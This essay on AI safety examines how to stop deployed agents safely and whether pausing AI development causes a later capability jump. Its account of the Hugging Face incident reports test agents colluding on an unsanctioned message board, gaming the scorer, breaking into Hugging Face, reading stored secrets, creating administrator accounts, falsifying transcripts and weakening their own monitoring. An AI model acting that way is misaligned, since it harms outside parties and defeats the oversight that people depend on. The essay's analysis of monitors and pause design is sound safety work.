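The benefit of stopping also comes mostly at the start. Braking for an unidentified object can save a life in less than a second, but a car that has waited ten minutes at a dark junction gains hardly any safety by waiting another minute. Companies can therefore remove much of the harm by limiting long waits, without making their cars slower to brake.

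## When should a deployed AI agent be paused, and how?

Operators should stop an AI agent immediately if it may be doing damage very quickly or damage that is hard to reverse. Otherwise, they can often do less harm by letting it reach a point where it can safely stop. A driverless car that brakes is no longer moving, though it may block the road, but a software agent that stops between two steps can leave a customer without an account or a supplier paid twice.

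### A task stopped halfway

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system. It is set to copy all the records, delete the old ones and then check the new ones for errors. An alarm stops it after the deletion but before the check. The copying damaged 200 records, but nobody knows that yet, so staff start using the new system and some customers receive the wrong bills. Staff could have gone back to the old system if the agent had stopped before the deletion, or would have had a list of the damaged records if it had run for another ten minutes.

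An operator who sees the alarm has four main options.

| Option | What happens to the records | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | The old records are gone, and nobody knows which new ones are damaged | The task is in a fragile state |
| Stop at the next checkpoint | The agent finishes the check, lists the 200 damaged records and stops | The agent itself is the danger and has ten more minutes to act |
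| Undo the completed steps | Software restores the old records from a backup and removes the new ones | There is no backup, or customers have changed their details since |
| Hand over to a person | Someone reads a log of the completed steps and decides what to do | Nobody is free, or the log is wrong |

An operator can also combine these, for example by stopping the agent immediately and asking a person whether to undo its work.

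The choice between stopping now and waiting for the checkpoint depends mainly on how much harm the agent could do in between. Let p be the probability that the agent is really doing harm, r the harm it would then do per minute, t the number of minutes to the checkpoint, and H the cost of leaving the task half done. Stopping now is better if

p × r × t > H

Suppose that stopping the agent immediately would require $2,000 worth of staff time to check the records by hand, and that the next checkpoint is ten minutes away. If the agent might be sending customers' details to an outsider, doing $50,000 of harm a minute, stopping immediately is better than waiting for the checkpoint whenever the chance of this is above 0.4%. If the worst possibility is that the agent is creating duplicate records, at $500 a minute, the chance has to be above 40%. This calculation is only for deciding how to pause,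 once the danger has passed the threshold for pausing.

Changing the order of the steps would help more than either kind of stop. If the agent checks the new records before it deletes the old ones, at least one good copy of every record always exists. H is then close to zero, and the operator can stop the agent at any time without much risk.

### Transactions, checkpoints and compensating actions

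One way software engineers deal with tasks that stop halfway is to use a *transaction*, a group of steps that either all take effect or all have no effect. A bank transfer, for instance, takes money out of one account and puts it into another. If the computer fails between the two steps, the database cancels the first. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The agent's changes become final only if the result meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for them.

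Transactions are easiest within a single database, which can keep every change provisional until the end. An agent that books a flight, pays for it and emails the traveller uses three companies' systems, and the airline won't hold a seat indefinitely while the agent finishes.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's progress from which it can restart. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but usually not the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that this includes payment systems, mailboxes and remote databases. If an agent emails 500 customers and its operator then restores a checkpoint from before the emails, the agent may email all 500 again.

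The latest checkpoint isn't always the right one to resume from, either. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an edit that fails a required check. Starting again would waste the approved work, and resuming from the latest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit. The agent should resume from the approved version if the approval still applies.

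A stop can also interrupt an agent while it is waiting for a reply. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message doesn't prove that a request had no effect. If an agent asked a bank to pay an invoice and never got an answer, asking again might pay it twice, but not asking might leave it unpaid. The agent can safely repeat the request if the bank gives each request an ID, records the ones it has completed, and ignores repeats. The operator can't add that protection if the bank doesn't offer it.

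A *compensating action* is a step that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. In a method from 1987 called a saga, engineers split a long task into small transactions and give each one a compensating action. If the task fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. SagaLLM, a 2025 version for AI agents, uses a language model to choose the actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may choose the wrong one or fill in the wrong details.

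This matters most when an operator has stopped an agent because they doubt its judgement, since that agent shouldn't then make the repairs. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, which assigns repairs to a separate undo agent that keeps a list of every completed action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets out six ways to intervene in an agent's work and calls rollback the most demanding, because it needs saved states and a compensating action for each tool.

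Some actions, such as publishing a password, cannot be reversed by a later action. *Atomix* (2026) holds irreversible actions back until the task is ready to become final. In its tests, the system released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) also hold irreversible actions in an outbox, and they make reversible changes on a private copy first. They report fewer irreversible failures, with a modest increase in delays and requests for approval. If an operator stops an agent that works this way, the risky messages may still be in the outbox and would not need to be undone.

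These systems can hold back only the actions that pass through them, so they should work well against honest mistakes but much less well against an agent that finds a way around them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stopping a faulty automated system too slowly could be expensive even before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, started the day with incorrectly installed new code, which set off an old, defective function. The function didn't register when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC. It eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

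Knight's system went on trading while staff looked for the cause. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm's risk-monitoring tool couldn't automatically stop orders when they passed a set limit. If the loss had built up evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have saved about $410 million, though the real figure could be quite different because prices moved throughout the morning. But a false alarm would mainly have delayed customers' orders, and the harm from that could hardly have come close to the loss.

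Knight was still in danger after the orders stopped because it had to get rid of the unwanted shares it had been left with, worth about $3.5 billion across 80 companies according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. The best time to stop was before trading began. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that morning identifying an error, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* says the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

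### What an earlier stop would have prevented at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case because OpenAI stopped its agents once before the attack and it didn't help. The agents were supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

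The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the software service that the agents had misused offline and begins repairs |
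| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 19 July | Another alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the decision of 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The test was internal and had no customers. Stopping it over a false alarm would have done little more than delay research, so even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified a stop.

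But a stop on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. On 5 July OpenAI took the affected service offline, and over the next day it closed the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the incident hadn't understood the significance of the message board. The model behind most of the attack had also been in training while an earlier message board was available, so ending one run wouldn't have removed anything it had learned there. The earlier stop would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had used the time to find and fix more than it did in July.

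Stopping the agents between 8 and 10 July would probably have been more effective, because the new message board could already be found but the agents hadn't yet entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on this test. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the attack, but a day is ample time to switch off a test.

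By 12 July, ending many of the runs was no longer enough to stop the attack. It wound down, but early the next day agents that were still running downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and recorded more than 17,000 attacker actions. It made the attack public on 16 July. For the next three days, the company that could stop the agents didn't know they were responsible, and Hugging Face couldn't stop them itself.

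The final delay did further damage, this time to OpenAI. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used material left behind by agents in earlier runs. Material that an agent leaves behind can therefore remain dangerous after the agent stops. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster, but this manual compensation couldn't make the copied data private again.

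OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough for an attack that took days to develop, but not for Knight Capital, which lost money at a rate of about $300 million every 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for staff.

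The company is also clarifying who may restart a run. A pause does little good if anyone who can message the agent can end it. One agent in the attack hesitated because it recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

Agents could sometimes stop themselves. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely. An agent that gives up on an impossible task has much less reason to look for a way around its restrictions.

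### Harm beyond the single task

A company that supplies an AI model can stop far more agents than any one operator can. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) says the government had cited national security. An agent that relied on either model would have stopped at whatever step it had reached, unless its operator had a replacement ready.

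Suppose a company has 400 agents moving records, and at any moment 5% of them have deleted old records but not yet checked the new ones. If all 400 stop at once, 20 will stop at that point. One employee who needs half an hour to sort out each task will take ten hours. A larger queue of this kind formed when driverless cars stopped across San Francisco. If every agent first runs to its next checkpoint, the employee may have nothing to repair. A short warning is therefore valuable when the stop is unrelated to the agents' behaviour, as with a legal order or planned maintenance.

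People may also depend on a service more than its owner realises. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Complaints don't measure harm, and these users still had another model. But a company that misjudges how people will react to a replacement could also misjudge the effects of withdrawing a service completely.

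Frequent false alarms cause harm more slowly, by tempting operators to switch the monitor off, which also removes the protection against real danger. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and an agent needs 200 steps to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With an error rate of 0.01%, it would be about 2%. Pausing only the flagged action while the agent continues with unrelated work would make false alarms less disruptive, much as Korea's sidecar stops program trading but lets other trades go on.

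Agents, as well as operators, can weaken a monitor. In October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. METR also found that agents in the July attack had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. They did this to deceive the test's scorer, but a monitor that relied on the same transcripts could be deceived too. Monitoring is safer if agents can't edit the records it uses. Agents might also rush to finish before a stop they could foresee, as traders may under the magnet effect, but this is an open question.

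### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Many systems used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness are high-risk, but an agent that only moves customer records might not be.

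The requirement isn't in force yet. After a delay approved in June 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the same dates for that article.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. In the customer records example, if the agent deleted records before checking them, a button that stopped it immediately would leave it in an unsafe state. Compliance would therefore depend on the order of the steps as well as on the button. A provider can't easily guarantee that order, because an agent may choose it during the task.

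Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that would have prepared for a much larger kind of stop. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would do so, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. When shutting a model down, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That clause was unusual in recognising that a shutdown can do harm, but it let developers decide how much weight to give that harm.

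A later California bill was weaker on this point. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the committee's version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability.

Official guidance leaves operators more freedom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. It also suggests considering simpler alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. Moving customer records is often repetitive, and a conventional program that always runs the same steps is much easier to stop safely than an agent.

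### Choosing how to stop an agent

Researchers have tested a few of these choices on AI agents, but the evidence for several others comes from trading software, driverless cars or a single incident.

| Design choice | Main evidence | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back irreversible actions until a check | Atomix and Cordon | Yes, in research systems |
| Put deletions and other irreversible steps last | Long-standing practice with databases | Untested |
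| Stop automatically when harm could build up within minutes | Knight Capital | Untested |
| Pause if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | The Hugging Face incident | In use at OpenAI, with no results yet |
| Restart only after finding and fixing the cause | The failed restart of 7 July | One incident |
| Reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible | The 198 unsolved tasks | In training at OpenAI, with no results yet |
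| Have a person review the situation before the agent moves again | The Cruise collision | Untested |
| Let agents reach checkpoints when a mass stop isn't urgent | The San Francisco power cut | Untested |

Holding back irreversible actions is the best place to start, because it reduces the harm from both late stops and false alarms. Its main drawback is delay, which matters little for a marketing email but could be serious for a message to a hospital. Automatic stops are also easy to justify where harm builds up quickly, even without tests on agents, as long as the operator knows what state a stop leaves the task in. Researchers could find that out by stopping agents at random moments in realistic tasks and comparing the damage left by an immediate stop, a stop at the next checkpoint, an undo and a handover.

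## Would a pause in AI development be followed by a faster jump?

AI development would probably jump faster after a pause that stopped only the training of larger models. A pause that also stopped research and slowed the building of data centres would leave much less to catch up on, and other technologies have rarely leapt forward when a restriction ended. People usually propose a pause to gain time for making AI safer, so it matters whether a burst of progress afterwards would cancel out the time gained.

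### How an overhang builds up

A new model's capability depends largely on how much computing power, or *compute*, a company uses to train it and how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Suppose a law imposes a one-year ban on training models more powerful than the best existing one. Chipmakers keep selling better chips, and data centres keep opening because customers still want to use the existing models. Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less compute, and companies save the money they would have spent on training. When the ban ends, a company can move chips from serving customers to training and put a year's improvements into a single model.

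The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) compares this unused compute to "dry tinder", which could fuel a very fast rise in capabilities once an international agreement ends. Something similar can happen without a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

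A simple formula gives the largest step that the first model after a pause could take:

Step = (yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)^(length of the pause in years)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research finding that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown about fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make each unit of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year, although its data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 37. Multiplying 4 by 3.5 gives about 14-fold annual growth in effective compute.

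| What keeps improving during the pause | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Only the compute a dollar buys, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| All the compute available for training | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| Available compute and algorithms | 3.7× | 14× | 196× |

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 14-fold step lets an AI agent complete tasks about 3.3 times as long. If an agent could complete a four-hour task when a one-year pause began, its successor after the pause could complete a 13-hour task. AI made about that much progress in a normal year between 2019 and 2025, so even a complete catch-up would leave it no further ahead than if there had been no pause.

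In a pause, the world loses the models that would have come in between. If a company normally trains a stronger model every six months, each is a 3.7-fold step up from the last. After a one-year pause, the company could go straight to a 14-fold step, and nobody would have found the faults of the model it skipped. After a two-year pause, it would have skipped three models.

The catch-up could also be slower or incomplete. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats as a main open question whether a company would return to where it would have been without the pause, or only resume its old rate of progress from where it stopped. An immediate catch-up is possible only if the chips and data centres already exist. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and that one very large Meta data centre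 takes four to five years to build. If companies cancelled such projects during a pause, they couldn't quickly replace them with the money they had saved.

### Belrose's case against a pause

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

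Belrose starts from the premise that engineers make complicated things safe by watching them fail, correcting them and trying again. Under a pause, safety researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought companies could already control fairly well. Before 2020 researchers had no general-purpose AI worth studying, and Belrose thinks their mostly theoretical work from that time was of little use for the systems companies later built.

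Governments would find it hard to stop progress in chips during an AI pause, because computer games, science and many businesses use them too. At the rate of improvement between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities could rise too quickly for researchers to find and correct faults. A gradual exit would help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage one, especially with countries outside the pause catching up.

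Chip improvements alone would add little during a short pause. A doubling every 2.5 years works out to only about 15% in six months, so most of the overhang would have to come from better algorithms and bigger budgets.

The point about weak models was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, though he wants to slow development, not halt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers a lot to study. Belrose's argument still applies to faults that appear only in stronger models, and the longer a pause lasts, the less researchers have left to learn from existing models.

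### A short pause before the critical period

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is open to slowing AI down but argues that a short, early pause could be wasted. Preparation is most useful in what Calero calls a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability to be worth studying but can't yet do serious damage. A good slowdown lengthens this window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays it, and if progress then accelerates to catch up, the window gets shorter.

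Suppose capability rises by one point a month from zero, and the critical period runs from 12 points to 18. After a six-month pause, capability rises by two points a month until it reaches the level it would have had without the pause.

| | Critical period begins | Critical period ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Pause from month 3 to month 9 | Month 13.5 | Month 18 | 4.5 months |
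| Pause from month 12 to month 18 | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |

The early pause reduces the most useful time by six weeks, while the same pause at the start of the critical period adds three months. Calero expects only a partial catch-up, which would make the loss smaller. The loss also shrinks if the critical period is far off, because the burst of progress would end before that period began.

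Nobody knows when the critical period will start, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. Calero therefore prefers restrictions that a government can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. A complete pause could still be right if dangerous capabilities might arrive abruptly and without warning, or if preparing for them would take a very long time. Extending the critical period also gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model.

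An overhang can also do harm before the pause ends. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries become able to break the rule, and each would gain more by doing so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries agree to stop when one is six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader much less time to notice and respond. The numbers are illustrative, but the time needed would shrink under almost any assumption in which compute keeps growing. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, adds that many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

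### Why less might build up

The size of an overhang depends heavily on what the pause covers. Calero cites an estimate that, at one company in one year, the final training run used only about a tenth of research and development compute. By that estimate, a ban on large training runs would leave about nine-tenths of the compute available for experiments, and companies might use the remaining tenth for experiments too.

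Something like a pause happened when AI companies stopped increasing the size of pretraining runs for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown partly to the time it takes to build data centres and partly to researchers having found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. They found those methods without a legal cap on pretraining, and a cap would give them an even stronger reason to look for more.

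A pause can be broader than that. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one in which a company stops both its largest training runs and its small-scale capabilities research, and moves staff to safety work and products. Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development itself, which would stop most algorithmic progress at participating companies.

Whitfill and colleagues' model shows why this could matter so much. It concerns an AI agent's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that the agent completes half the time. This doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, and these need compute as well. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress in two ways, and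 the result is a simple proportion:

Growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute for research and training

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Accounting for human researchers as well as experiments makes the slowdown 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

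If the model is right, a pause that restricts experiments along with training prevents most of the algorithmic overhang from forming. But the model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without more chips. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. Existing AI systems might therefore keep finding better algorithms during a pause, even with few chips for experiments. The evidence linking compute to time horizon within a model family comes from only two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The model also describes a steady slowdown, so it can't show what would happen if companies stopped and then restarted.

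Money might not build up during a pause either. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026), who opposes a pause, argues that AI depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, and that a pause would frighten investors away and leave only the slow improvement of chips. If so, a jump would be unlikely, but anyone who wants the benefits of advanced AI would count the lost investment as harm.

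However, demand for chips wouldn't disappear. In late 2025 the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Other companies would keep buying chips, and the developers would still need them to serve customers. Calero thinks that a six-month pause would hardly affect the chip industry, but that several years of weaker demand could slow it, because manufacturers learn by producing in volume. If that happened, the overhang from a long pause would be much smaller than the 14-fold yearly growth in the first table implies.

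### Would a faster climb be more dangerous?

Catching up quickly could even reduce the danger, according to one of Gan's calculations. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which adds up month by month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance and not on how long it takes.

Gan considers a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The world spends the extra year with a comparatively weak model, then passes through the dangerous stages faster because companies have more compute. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because the world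 spends it with a dangerous model in use.

The 75% figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project and isn't a measurement. More importantly, the result holds only if speed itself does no extra harm. Belrose believes fast progress is dangerous because it leaves too little time to correct mistakes, and Gan acknowledges that in that case the catch-up could add risk. The calculation also assumes that researchers learn nothing at any stage, whereas Calero and Belrose expect the most useful safety research to come from models close to the dangerous level.

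In the same paper, Gan points out that companies don't have to go faster just because they have an overhang. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that waited a year could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. Competition would make that hard to do voluntarily, so it would probably need a rule that continued after the pause.

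The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late, when the risks are greatest and more capable AI can help with safety work. But it also sees benefits in an early slowdown, which gives governments practice, sets a precedent for stronger action, and may give companies time to improve their security before they have a model that other countries badly want to steal.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

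If overhangs were common, the history of technology should contain many of them. In 2023 a researcher looked through several hundred graphs of cost, output and record performance in a wide range of technologies. The researcher was looking for a steady rise, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend.

The land speed record was the only good match for a pause followed by a faster jump. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed.

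Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but technical problems caused the slow periods. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was almost completely lifted. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, although there are no good figures on whether alcohol suddenly became cheaper to produce.

Temporary bans often leave permanent rules behind, which may partly explain the lack of examples. In 1974 scientists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. When they resumed, they had to follow strict guidelines. A ban can also drive investors and talented people into other fields, and it reduces demand for what the banned industry used to buy.

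This is evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it isn't strong evidence that AI would avoid one. Very few important technologies have stopped for a fixed time and then restarted freely, so an overhang has had few chances to appear. The land speed record is a worrying exception. Racing cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, which improved regardless of the record. AI developers buy a much larger share of AI chips, but if a pause covered only the largest training runs, most of the demand for chips would remain.

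Warships are a disputed case. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty sharply limited battleship building and the size of the great powers' fleets, but the system of limits collapsed in the second half of the 1930s. Aircraft improved throughout those years, and during the Second World War the United States built more than 100 aircraft carriers, many of them small. By one set of figures, the total tonnage of its navy rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

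That growth is weak evidence of an overhang. Among the great powers, only the United States, and perhaps Italy, showed the pattern. The tonnage figures mix warships with supply ships and contain large errors. Most importantly, the United States would have built a huge fleet to fight Japan with or without the earlier treaties, and countries that aren't at war don't normally multiply their navies because a treaty has expired.

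### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is closer to a negotiated pause in AI. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but weapons designers kept working. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had carried out nearly 60 tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

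The table gives approximate totals for the three countries. Counts differ slightly, mainly over what qualifies as a test.

| Year | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1956 | 33 |
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 |
| 1961 | 69 |
| 1962 | 177 |

Testing in 1962 was far above that of any earlier year, as expected in a rebound. The United States also carried out some of its 1958 tests early, with more than 30 in the last seven weeks before it stopped testing. The three countries averaged about 68 tests a year from 1956 to 1958, and about 62 from 1959 to 1962. By this count, the moratorium mostly delayed tests from its own years to the two that followed.

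The moratorium may still have prevented some tests. The yearly total had been rising steeply, so without a pause it might have stayed well above 68. In 1963 the three countries also banned all but underground tests, and the earlier negotiations helped prepare that treaty.

It's also hard to tell how much of the burst came from stored-up designs. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and superpower relations were very bad, which gave both sides a reason to test more. But nobody can improvise nearly 60 nuclear tests in a few months, so the Soviet Union must have prepared for many of them during the moratorium. The United States restarted more slowly and did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, which suggests that a country that lets its preparations lapse can't catch up quickly.

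For AI, the nuclear test moratorium is better evidence of a rush of activity after a pause than of a jump in capability. The number of test explosions doesn't measure how much the bombs improved, just as the number of training runs wouldn't measure how much AI models improved. The moratorium does show that rivals can use a pause to prepare for its end.

### What would settle the question

Companies could test part of this argument now by restricting a research team to small experiments for six months, then using the team's methods in a full-size training run. If most of the improvements still worked, a cap on large runs alone would leave a big algorithmic overhang. If most failed, researchers would have to redo much of the work after the pause, and the first new model would be a smaller step.

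During a real pause, orders for chips and data centres would be the best early sign of whether a faster jump would come afterwards. Steady orders would mean that an overhang of computing power was building up at nearly the full rate, while cancelled projects would take years to replace. Officials could track these orders and adjust the end of the pause accordingly.

Whether a jump is dangerous is a separate question, which researchers could study by testing safeguards designed for one model on later models, some slightly stronger and some much stronger. If two small steps, with a chance to repair the safeguards after each, left fewer serious faults than one large step to the same level, that would support Belrose's view that speed itself does harm. If the faults depended only on the final level of capability, Gan's calculation would look more realistic.

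Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, which runs from November 2026 to January 2027 according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), is a small live test. If the company then trains a larger model than it had planned, or makes up the lost weeks, that would suggest catch-up. But six weeks is short and other research is continuing, so a quick recovery would be weak evidence about a longer pause that also stopped research.

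## Would a pause in AI development cost more than it prevents?

A short pause would probably prevent more harm than it causes if researchers can use the time to cut the chance of human extinction by about one percentage point, and if the main rivals stop too. A pause that only the more careful companies observe could raise the danger, and a pause lasting decades would be justified only if the danger were much larger. An overhang would add to the harm, but critics worry at least as much about work moving elsewhere, medical advances arriving late and a ban that nobody lifts.

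### The case for stopping soon

The open letter of 2023 asked for six months, and the leading companies carried on training. Supporters of a pause now want far longer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the most pessimistic about AI. In the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, MIRI says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Developers don't understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. A system that outperformed people at everything and had its own goals could take control from them, and MIRI thinks that would probably end in human extinction.

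*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, adds three dangers and rates four possible futures on each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
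| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements. The team lists slower benefits from AI as a drawback of a halt, and thinks it could take decades of research to learn how to resume safely.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Verification is central because the parties wouldn't trust one another. People could keep using today's AI, so the halt would deprive them only of the benefits of stronger systems.

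The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland explains that the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks Amodei's extra year or two wouldn't be enough, because making the danger very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland considers a deal probably necessary.

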